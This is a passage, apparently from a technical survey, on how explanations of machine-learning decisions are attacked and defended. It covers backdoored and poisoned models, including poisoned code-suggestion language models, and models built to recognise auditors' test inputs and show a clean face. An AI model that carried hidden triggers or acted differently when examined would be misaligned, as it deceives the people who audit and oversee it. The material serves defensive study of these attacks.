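Researchers can sometimes prove that an explanation is robust. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where its output is linear, so the gradient is constant within each region. Software can calculate a distance within which the input cannot leave its region. This guarantee applies to plain gradients and only around the input tested. Another approach averages the model's behaviour over noisy inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee that most of the top-ranked features will stay the same.

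### Smoothing the explanation

One defence is to smooth out the sharp curvature that makes the attack possible. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. In the example f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), using noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 and an unlimited number of copies would give slopes of about 1.1 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = π/1000, instead of 11 and −9. With 50 copies, each slope would typically still have a random error of about 1.

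Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative called β-smoothing. It leaves the network that makes the decision unchanged but computes the explanation on a version that uses softplus with a low β in place of ReLU. They prove that for a one-layer network, this is equivalent to averaging over a particular kind of noise. β-smoothing needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50.

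Both methods largely recovered the original explanations of manipulated images. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation, but in the experiments this worked much less well than attacking the unsmoothed one.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that β-smoothing uses one network to decide and another to explain, which they think defeats the purpose of the explanation. This is a serious problem for describing exactly how the network responded at one input, but it matters less for estimating the effect of a realistic change. In the example, raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.008, so the smoothed slope is a much better guide to that change than the unsmoothed slope of 11.

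### Averaging several methods

Rieger and Hansen propose averaging the results of several explanation methods. An attack on one method often has much less effect on another, so an attacker who doesn't know which methods are in use may fail.

They also tested an attacker who knows exactly which methods go into the average, and found that averaging weakened the attack but did not stop it. Over 100 images, they measured how much closer the attack brought each explanation to the attacker's target. The correlation with the target rose by 0.54 for the average of three methods, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. The overlap between the most important 10% of pixels rose by 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods. By a third measure, mean squared error, the average did barely better than plain gradients.

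Rieger and Hansen also prove that, if there is one true explanation, the squared error of the average can't exceed the mean squared error of the methods in it. The average can still be worse than the best single method. A more basic problem is that the methods may measure different things. In the loan example, the gradient is (2, −3, 1) and the Shapley values are (−2, −6, 0). Both are correct, but their average gives income a score of 0, which suggests that income didn't matter. Averaging makes more sense for methods that measure roughly the same thing.

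### Training a more robust model

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Explanation-aware versions also penalise the model if an attack changes its explanations.

Noppel compared the two approaches on small colour images, using Grad-CAM, an explanation method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. In the main tests, the goal of the attacks was to make the explanation a fixed square. Seven people judged whether sample explanations looked close enough to the square, and Noppel used their answers to set the threshold for a successful attack.

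Ordinary adversarial training protected explanations surprisingly well. Attacks that aimed to produce the square without changing the prediction succeeded 0% of the time against all three standard versions, although none had trained on attacks against explanations. The same attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against two explanation-aware versions that had trained on prediction-preserving attacks. Those two versions resisted them when trained on attacks against predictions instead. This suggests that the choice of training attacks matters more than the extra penalty, but Noppel says the reasons remain unclear.

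The explanation-aware versions also took about six times as long to train, at roughly 600 seconds for each pass through the training data instead of 91 to 96. Their accuracy on unaltered images often stayed above 80%, which was better than the ordinary versions, but the original networks had reached at least 91.5%. Noppel concludes that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit. His results cover one explanation method, one network design and one set of small images, so they may not hold for medical scans or loan applications.

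Noppel also criticises earlier evaluations for measuring only how much explanations change under attack. A model that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score. He therefore checks whether explanations of unaltered images still resemble those of the original network. This check is imperfect because retraining can change how a network reaches its decisions, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

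Unlike β-smoothing, adversarial training allows the same network to make the decision and supply the explanation. However, it only helps with future decisions.

### Is a fragile explanation false?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a fragile explanation can be correct. The gradient is accurate at both the original and the attacked input, and the two explanations differ because the network responds differently at each. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) similarly argues that the models need to improve because better explanation methods are not enough. Baniecki and Biecek say it is still debated whether to fix the methods or the models.

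The argument is convincing for plain gradients. In the ripple example, slopes of 11 and −9 are both exact, so neither is unfaithful. They are poor explanations because they describe the effect of tiny changes, when people usually want to know about larger ones. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's slopes in directions that lead away from realistic data can take any value without affecting its answers on that data, so even a correct gradient may have little to do with what the model learned. The argument is weaker for methods such as guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients and so doesn't measure the network's sensitivity.

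If only the altered image survives, an investigator can have a faithful explanation of the network's response to it and still not know what the explanation of the original would have been. If the attacker could have shifted every pixel value by up to 8, any image within that distance might be the original. To pass the inference test, the explanation must be the same for all of these images. When the attacker left the class unchanged, a proof of robustness around the altered image, with δ set to the attacker's limit, would show that the explanations match to within ε.

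Rerunning the explanation on randomly altered copies is easier, but it can only reveal instability. A stable result doesn't rule out an attack, because deliberate alterations can change explanations that random noise leaves unchanged. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of the original image could compare the two files to determine whether the image was altered, then run the explanation on the original.

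## Tampered models and poisoned training data

If someone has altered a model or its training data, a trustworthy copy of the input is not enough to explain the model's decisions well. Backdoors are especially difficult to handle because a model with one behaves normally until an input includes a particular pattern, called the trigger.

### Can an explanation expose a backdoor?

There is a hopeful argument that it can:

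1. A backdoor changes the output only when the trigger is present, so the model must use the trigger.
2. A feature attribution shows which parts of the input the model used.
3. The attribution for an input with the trigger will therefore show the trigger.

Explanation methods can sometimes act as detectors by picking out suspicious patches in images, as Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) note in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. But an attribution is the result of a particular calculation, so it may not show everything the model used.

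Suppose a corrupt supplier makes the lender's model add 10 points whenever the decimal part of the income is between .006 and .008. The refused applicant, with income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address, pays the supplier to reveal this rule and reports an income of 3.007. The score is now 6.014 − 12 + 3 + 10 = 7.014, and the lender approves the loan.

| Explanation of the approval | Income | Debt | Years at address | Total |
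|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| Shapley values, reference income 4 | 8.014 | −6 | 0 | 2.014 |
| Shapley values, reference income 4.007 | −2 | −6 | 0 | −8 |

The gradient is the same as for the untampered formula, because a very small change in income leaves the bonus in place. The Shapley values with the usual reference do reveal a problem, because a below-average income counts heavily in the applicant's favour, but they don't identify the decimals as the cause. If the reference applicant's income also contains the trigger, the bonus cancels out and the Shapley values match those for the original refusal. The only clue is then that the reference applicant scores 15.014 instead of 5.

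The argument also assumes that the investigator has an input containing the trigger, but there may be no such input until someone uses the backdoor. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the main reason defending against poisoned training data is so difficult.

### Models trained to mislead

An attacker can also train a model to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) describes early work from 2019 by Heo, Joo and Moon, who adjusted a neural network's weights to undermine its explanations without reducing its performance.

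Later attacks combined this with a trigger. Noppel built models that give correct predictions and normal explanations for ordinary inputs, but switch to the attacker's choice of both when the trigger appears. This method also allows all three types of attack that work through altered inputs. The explanation-preserving version, which Kadir and colleagues call "full disguise", contradicts the hopeful argument because the trigger changes the prediction while the explanation looks like the one an untampered model would give.

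Kadir and colleagues reproduced these attacks on small colour images. In the version that preserves predictions, the altered models still classified 91% of ordinary images correctly. When the attackers' training targeted the mean squared error of the explanations, that error was about 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.13 to 0.33 on images with the trigger. Someone who tested such a model only on ordinary images would have little reason to suspect it.

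Kadir and colleagues also found a defence that uses batch normalization layers, which many image networks contain. These layers rescale the network's internal signals using values learned in training. The attacks left traces in these values, so the researchers replaced them with a rescaling computed from the images being classified. This reduced the attacks' success rate by about 99% and the error in the explanations by about 91%, with no retraining. Softplus smoothing, which helps against altered inputs, gave limited protection. With two of the three explanation methods, the median rank correlation with the original explanations stayed below 0.3.

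The defence may not hold up against an attacker who expects it, since the tests used attacks that others had already published. Kadir and colleagues also showed that attacks succeed on networks without batch normalization layers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier and checks the classifier's accuracy on held-back cases. The company then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few insignificant digits of the loan amount to guarantee approval.

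Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that receives a different decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

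| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse |
| Queries, weights and training data | Random Fourier features, a network with one layer of random cosine units | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Queries, weights and training data | Networks with one layer of random ReLU units | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |

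The result for queries relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and if it is, the backdoor activates. Without the key, even someone who reads the model's code cannot efficiently find an input on which its output differs from the original model's. They might notice the signature check, though, since this construction does not hide it.

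In the results for full access, the supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. An auditor could check the data and the code and find nothing wrong, so the random numbers are also part of the chain of evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them or demand proof that the supplier drew them fairly.

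The theorem applies to explanation methods, because any method that runs in a reasonable time is an efficient algorithm. If its results reliably differed between backdoored and honest models, it would be the kind of test that the theorem rules out. An investigator without the key or a triggered input therefore can't find such a backdoor by running more explanations, whichever method they choose.

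With the signature construction, an explanation can still be adequate for an applicant who has had no help from the key's owner, because that applicant will almost certainly get the same decision as from the original model. The guarantee also stops protecting the attacker once the backdoor has been used and the evidence survives, because an investigator who finds both the original input and the triggered one can see that a trivial change reversed the decision. In the constructions that withstand full access, the trigger is the same addition to every input, so one such pair reveals the key.

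The theorem also does not show that backdoors in general are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that the full-access results apply only to very specific training algorithms.

Later work has narrowed that gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a full-access guarantee for standard image networks. On one dataset of small images, its backdoors succeeded 93.5–99.6% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. It also criticises the 2022 work for not establishing how much the key helps an attacker, who may be able to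 find equally effective alterations without it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that further training by gradient descent does not change. They also analysed averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

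Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. They therefore query the model at random points that are usually far away. For a rule that is close to linear, they pick two such points on a straight line with the target, extrapolate from the two scores to estimate the target's score, and take the median of repeated estimates.

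For the applicant at (3.007, 4, 3), two suitable points are (3.507, 3, 4) and (4.507, 1, 6). Neither contains the trigger, and the model scores them 2.014 and 12.014. They lie on a line through the applicant, one step and three steps away, so the score rises by 5 per step. Going back one step from the first point to the applicant gives −2.986, the score the honest formula would have given. This removes the 10-point bonus without anyone needing to know it existed.

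The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the buyer can check with a random sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a nearly linear rule, which the attacker cannot influence because it is a fact about the world. More features do not require more queries, but errors can grow in proportion to the number of features. Similar results cover polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that medical scans follow such a simple rule, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

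Other methods require prior knowledge of the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a language model's weights to remove backdoors, but someone must first identify the trigger and how the attacker inserts it.

Removal only helps with future decisions, since explaining the earlier approval still requires the original model. But comparing the two scores, 7.014 and −2.986, shows that the approval did not follow the model's usual pattern.

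### Poisoned reference data

Some explanations depend on a data set as well as a model, so an attacker can change them without touching the model. One example is a partial-dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To calculate the point for a debt of 4, the software sets everyone's debt to 4, keeps their other features as they are, and averages the scores. In general, for a value z and N people:

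PD(z) = (1/N) · Σ f(person i, with the chosen feature set to z)

With the lender's original formula, different data would move the plot for debt up or down, but its slope would always be −3. Adding the earlier rule, which subtracts another point for anyone with income below 4 and debt above 3, gives the plot an extra drop just above a debt of 3. The size of the drop equals the proportion of people in the data with incomes below 4. If someone supplies data that contains only incomes of 4 or more, the drop disappears and the plot no longer shows the rule.

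Baniecki and colleagues did something similar with a model that predicted heart attacks. They changed resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate in the reference data but left age and ten other features alone. Depending on the changes, they could make the model's output appear either to rise or to fall with age. The average distance between the original and altered distributions was only 0.027 in one case and 0.021 in the other, where 0 means identical. They could also hide the model's dependence on a patient's sex.

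More complex models were often more vulnerable. For gradient-boosted decision trees, the distortion rose from 1 to 321 on the researchers' scale as the number of trees grew from 10 to 320. Random forests, which average many trees, were much more stable. The attack assumes that the auditor has no access to the original data.

Shapley values have the same weakness, since they depend on the reference. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) consider a company that must show an auditor whether its model relies on gender. The auditor sees the model's outputs for everyone but, for privacy reasons, gets the full details of only a sample of people. The company picks a sample that makes gender look unimportant but whose outputs are similar enough to those of the full set to pass statistical tests.

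Giving the auditor a biased sample reduced SHAP's attribution for the sensitive feature by up to 90%. In a data set on people's incomes, gender went from having the most negative attribution to ranking sixth. Rerunning SHAP doesn't help, because the auditor has the same sample and gets the same result. A better safeguard is for the auditor to draw the sample at random from the full list, which need not expose more people's data.

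### Tracing a bad output to poisoned records

Poisoned training data changes the model itself. An attribution may then faithfully describe a rule that the model learned from the attacker's data, and investigators have to examine the training data to find out where the rule came from.

Checking the records one at a time works poorly, because an attack usually depends on a group of them and removing one has little effect. When Shan and colleagues tried this with influence functions on a network for small images, both precision (the share of flagged records that are really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that the method flags) were below 69%. They instead group records by their effect on the model and use a fast approximation to make the model "unlearn" a group. If the bad output persists without that group, its records are probably not poisoned, and the software sets them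 aside. The process repeats until the only records left are those likely to be poisoned.

Shan and colleagues' method achieved precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six types of attack on image and malware classifiers. It needs the complete training data, the model and the input that caused the error, and it assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the data.

These results don't carry over to every kind of model. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied models that suggest computer code, in tests that usually had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues' method missed 17–89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues' own tool, CodeTracer, uses a separate language model to describe the unsafe behaviour in the bad suggestion, then looks for training files with the same behaviour. It missed at most 3% of the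 poisoned files, and removing the files it found cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less.

When poisoned files are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the files it flags. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05%. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean.

CodeTracer also relies on the bad output resembling the data that caused it, but it doesn't always. Language models trained on insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to trace such answers back to the code by comparing how training on each text would change the model's weights. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher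 than a random secure one 60.4% of the time with one model and 86.5% with another, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores can help developers filter training data, but they are weak evidence against any particular example.

Poisoned texts are easier to trace when a system looks up documents as it answers, because investigators can concentrate on what it retrieved. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a method that traces poisoned texts with accuracy above 97.4% and misses fewer than 3.2% of them.

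### Why an attribution cannot name the culprit

Suppose an investigator correctly works out that the decimals in the applicant's income added 10 points to the score. This explains why the model approved the loan, but not who put the rule there. An attribution h(f, x) depends only on the model, the input and the method's settings, including any reference data. If a supplier, a hacker or a dishonest employee could each have produced the same model, the attribution would be identical in all three cases, so no improvement in attribution methods would reveal who did it.

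A model can also learn a suspicious pattern by accident. If one branch of a lender recorded incomes in an unusual format and approved nearly everyone, a model trained on its files may have learned to associate that format with approval. An attribution could not distinguish this accident from sabotage.

Finding the poisoned records can help an investigator trace where they came from. Shan and colleagues combine these findings with logs of each record's origin, which can point to a dishonest data vendor or a hacked server. Signed models can similarly help show at what stage someone changed the model. But an attacker can also try to frame someone else. Gao and colleagues warn that a fabricated report of a bad output could cast suspicion on clean records, and they recommend that a person review such reports.

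In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al.) describes a way to trace a bad output directly to the participants who sent harmful updates. This comes closer to identifying the attacker, but an intruder may have sent those updates from an honest participant's computer.

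## Operators who give false explanations

A lender that discriminates on purpose knows why it refused an applicant and wants to hide the reason from everyone else. Because it operates the system, it can give a false explanation without attacking anything. By contrast, a lender that finds poisoned records in its own system usually wants to know what they did.

### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an operator who gives false explanations to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Admitting this would get him into legal trouble, so he blames something else, such as their white shoes. A person he refuses can check that their own shoes are white, but not whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

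An online service can do the same with software. Le Merrer and Trédan call a model legitimate if changing the forbidden features, such as ethnicity, never changes its decision. A dishonest service takes three steps:

1. It runs its real model on the person's data to get a decision.
2. It finds a legitimate model that makes the same decision about this person.
3. It explains the legitimate model and sends that explanation with the real decision.

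Suppose a regulator bans lenders from using postcodes because they reveal applicants' ethnicity. One lender secretly takes 6 points off every applicant in the east of the city. An applicant from the east has income 4, debt 3 and three years at the address. The usual formula gives 8 − 9 + 3 = 2, an approval, but the hidden rule lowers the score to −4, a refusal. The lender could conceal the rule by explaining either of two substitutes.

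| | Real model | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2·income − 3·debt + years, minus 6 in the east | 2·income − 4·debt + years | 2·income − 3·debt + years − 6 |
| This applicant | −4, refused | −1, refused | −4, refused |
| With debt cut to 2 | −1, refused | 3, approved | −1, refused |
| Living in the west | 2, approved | −1, refused | −4, refused |

With substitute A, the lender can blame the applicant's above-average debt. This is risky, because the lender will still refuse an applicant who cuts the debt to 2 and applies again. Substitute B is safer for the lender. It takes 6 points off everybody, so it gives the same decision as the real model after any change this applicant could make, except moving house. Le Merrer and Trédan build similar substitutes for decision trees by deleting the questions about forbidden features and keeping the branch that the person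 would have followed.

Half of all legitimate models would work as the lender's substitute. Every legitimate model has a legitimate opposite that approves everyone it refuses and refuses everyone it approves, so exactly one model in each pair refuses this applicant. A single refusal with a single explanation therefore can't show whether the lender used postcodes, because an honest or a dishonest lender could have given both. The answer fails the inference test.

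The lender may not need a substitute. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have led to approval, when belonging to the favoured group would have done so too. In the loan example, an income of 6 would raise the applicant's score to 0. That counterfactual is true of the real model, but it conceals the postcode rule as well as a false explanation would.

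### Catching the lie with several answers

Someone in the west with the same income, debt and years at the address would score 2 and get the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, because they have the same legitimate features but receive different decisions. A model has at least one incoherent pair exactly when it uses a forbidden feature. Testing every possible input would therefore show whether the model uses one, but there are usually far too many inputs to test.

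Decisions alone, however many, prove nothing unless they include an incoherent pair, because some legitimate model will fit them all. But the explanations can still contradict one another or the decisions. For example, a lender that used substitute A would expose its explanation as false if it refused the applicant again at a debt of 2.

To see how hard incoherent pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a data set that describes 1,000 bank customers with 24 features. They treated four features as forbidden. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the forbidden features with those of the other 49 in turn and counted how often the network's decision changed.

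| Feature changed | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The last column gives the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.99, where p is the share of decisions that changed. Le Merrer and Trédan give larger numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these do not follow from their percentages. Setting one forbidden feature to a random value worked more often, in 8.09% of attempts, but a service may be able to recognise such artificial profiles.

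Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user is unlikely to catch the lie. A regulator could easily make a few hundred queries, though, unless the service limits how many it answers. Users could also pool their results, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing. In either case, the investigators need to know every feature the model uses, because two people who look the same to them may differ in a feature they don't know about.

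The networks in this experiment were ordinary credit models, not designed to discriminate. A strongly biased model is easier to expose. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from the west but would approve only 30% of them if they lived in the east, and nobody would gain approval by living in the east. Then 30% of pairs that differ only in postcode are incoherent, and testing 13 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. Finding no incoherent pairs rules out only discrimination common enough to have shown up in the test.

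### Substitutes that make a model look fair

If a group of rejected applicants sues, the lender needs one explanation that accounts for all of their decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, the paper that introduced the term, showed that a substitute model can often provide it. Their software searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

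Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different decisions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The setting β controls how much weight the software gives to fairness, and λ controls how much it gives to brevity.

On US census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the best list agreed with the real model on 90.8% of people. The gap between men and women was 0.058 for the list and 0.13 for the real model. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the real model but the least important in the list. The method worked less well on records of reoffending in Florida. The gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the real model on only 74.8% of decisions, so anyone who compared the two would find a mismatch in about one case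 in four.

Explaining decisions one at a time was easier. For each of 2,634 women the census model had rejected, the software found rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap between men and women with similar profiles.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a substitute's agreement with the real model is not a good test of whether it accurately represents that model's fairness. On four data sets, their substitutes were less than half as unfair as the real models but still agreed with them on more than 81% to 96% of people, depending on the data. Agreement stayed about as high for people outside the group that was suing and when the operator updated its model, although the researchers had expected it to fall in both cases.

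With two groups of equal size, flipping 5% of all decisions is enough to narrow the gap in approval rates by 10 percentage points. A substitute can therefore match the real model for about 95% of people and differ on precisely those whom the real model treats unfairly. An auditor should look at who the exceptions are as well as how many there are. As another check, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all simple models that closely match the real one. A wide range means the operator had plenty of room to choose a flattering explanation.

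### Models that recognise an auditor's questions

An auditor who distrusts the lender's explanations could run LIME or SHAP on the model independently. But these methods create artificial applicants who often look unlike real loan applicants. For example, one may have spent 3.4 years at an address when the application form accepts only whole years, or be 20 years old with 25 years of work experience.

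A dishonest lender can exploit this by using the postcode rule for realistic applications and a harmless rule for everything else. The auditor's explanation then correctly describes the answers the model gave, but those answers reveal little about how the model treats real applicants.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, first demonstrated this with models that decided purely by race or gender. They added a detector for artificial inputs and a decoy rule based on a harmless feature. With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first for 91% to 100% of people, depending on the data set. SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first for 84% to 100% of people. The detector used to fool SHAP also mistook some real people for artificial inputs, so the disguised models made the same decision as the original biased models for only 75% to 91% of people.

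The detector has to be fairly accurate. On the Florida records, LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. Baniecki and Biecek list more focused data sampling as one defence, since it makes the questions harder to distinguish from real applications.

### Testing explanations for signs of fairwashing

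In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues reported tests of AXE, a measure that avoids artificial inputs. It scores an explanation by how well the features listed in it predict the model's decisions about real people. Suppose the lender says that debt was the main reason for refusing the applicant from the east. AXE finds the real applicants whose debts were closest to 3. If the model approved most of them, debt is a poor predictor of this refusal, which counts against the explanation. AXE repeats the check for other applicants, using the most important features in each one's explanation, and its final score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly.

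Rawal and colleagues recreated Slack and colleagues' attack on the same three data sets, with up to two decoy features. They then wrote competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others naming a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all 10 comparisons, with correct explanations scoring at least 0.955 and decoys at most 0.765. Two older measures, which test how changing the features affects the model's output, failed 3 and 7 times.

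This was a relatively easy test, because the disguised models used a single protected feature when deciding about real people. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts decisions, not whether the model uses it. If almost everyone in the east had moved there recently, years at the address would predict refusals nearly as well as postcode. An explanation based on a short stay would then score well, even if the model had ignored years at the address.

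Another proposal is to combine LIME and SHAP, because a disguise designed for one often works poorly against the other. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On the Florida records, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. The researchers acknowledge that they used detectors designed for LIME or SHAP, not one built to fool the combination.

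Multiplying the values also creates problems. For the applicant in the first loan example, LIME gives debt a weight of −3 and SHAP gives it −6. Their product is +18, which makes debt appear to count in the applicant's favour. If an attacker reduces either method's value for race to zero, the product is also zero, even if the other method clearly detects the bias. Slack and colleagues show a LIME explanation in which their disguise changed the value for race from −0.42 to 0. AXE looks more promising, provided the auditor can get trustworthy data.

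### Samples chosen by the operator

AXE and other checks on real decisions can fail if the operator chooses which decisions the auditor sees. Laberge and colleagues showed that a biased sample can hide a model's use of gender from SHAP. A biased sample can also make the model's decisions look fair to an auditor who uses no explanation method.

Suppose the lender approves 30% of applicants from the east and 60% from the west. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.5. US guidelines often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. If the lender hands over 20 files from each area, it can include 8 approvals from the east and 10 from the west, for a ratio of 0.8. This would give the auditor little reason for suspicion, because a random sample would contain 8 or more approvals from the east about 23% of the time. With 200 files from each area,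 the lender would need 80 and 100 approvals. A random sample should contain about 60 and 120, and chance would rarely produce differences that large.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested how far an operator could mislead an auditor. In their setup, the operator gives the auditor a sample, and a supervisor with access to the full data uses seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative. The operator knows which tests to expect and can keep drawing samples until one passes. It can also alter records, for example by replacing one person's data with another's.

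The researchers looked for the highest ratio that passed all seven tests, using samples of 10% or 20% of the data.

| What the model predicted | Real ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (older census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
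| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The operator could reach 0.8 on three of the seven data sets, even with the larger samples. Two of the three models had started fairly close to the threshold. The third, the fraud model, started further away, but it gave so few positive results that changing a small number of records was enough. On the other four data sets, the tests kept the operator well below 0.8.

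Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples, a combination of tests, and not letting the operator choose the sample freely. The last is the most important. A supervisor with the full data can discover discrimination without the tests by calculating the true ratio directly, but the tests are useful for showing that the operator tried to hide it.

### Explanations when interests conflict

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are the wrong approach when the two sides want different things. Such explanations can be useful to a company and doctors who are working together to improve a system that detects skin cancer. But when an applicant wants to challenge a bank's refusal, the bank has an interest in giving an explanation that nobody can challenge.

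Their argument has two parts. The first is that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so a bank can choose a convenient one without saying anything demonstrably false. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and even the model, since several models may be equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person using one common type of model trained on the German Credit data. In another experiment, two models made the same prediction about diabetes in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases.

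Reputation offers little protection against false explanations. Someone who gives explanations to the same people for years has a reason to be truthful, because those people would eventually stop trusting a liar. But a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has no chance to test it against others.

An examiner needs to be able to query a bank's model to check whether the bank's explanation matches it. But an examiner who can do that may as well test the model's decisions for discrimination directly, which makes the explanation redundant.

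Bordt and colleagues largely accept that the problem lies with explanations the operator controls, and that audits with access to the model avoid it. They say that an examiner who has the source code and training data can rule out manipulated explanations but cannot identify a uniquely correct one. They still advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and run their own tests.

The reply can go further than they do. Although "Why was I refused?" may have several correct answers, "Would you have approved me if I had lived in the west?" has only one. An examiner can run the real model on the applicant's file with the postcode changed and get a score of 2, an approval. That is an adequate explanation if there is good evidence that this model made the decision. The applicant may need it even if the examiner has already proved discrimination, because a gap in approval rates does not show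 whether the postcode mattered in this case. The first part of the argument is therefore a good reason not to let the operator choose the question and the method, but not a reason to give up on explanations.

Bordt and colleagues also suggest that a society unwilling to give operators any discretion should forbid black-box models and require ones that people can read directly. Operators could then no longer choose an explanation method, but a lender could still publish one formula and use another.

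Giving the examiner access to the model has the same weakness, because the lender could provide a clean version. Lafargue and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and followed the rules only while being tested. Le Merrer and Trédan hope that cryptographic proofs will eventually solve this problem. Until then, an examiner can compare the model's output with decision letters that applicants have kept. A version without the postcode rule would approve the applicant from the east, even though that applicant has a refusal letter.

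## Missing records and unavailable explanations

Decision letters can expose a lender that shows an examiner the wrong model, but they contain little more than the outcome. The examiner needs the lender's records to reconstruct the decision. Even an honest lender may be unable to supply them, in which case there may be no adequate explanation.

An explanation can become unavailable in four ways:

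- The system never recorded the evidence.
- Someone deleted it. This could be an intruder covering their tracks or a lender following its own deletion schedule.
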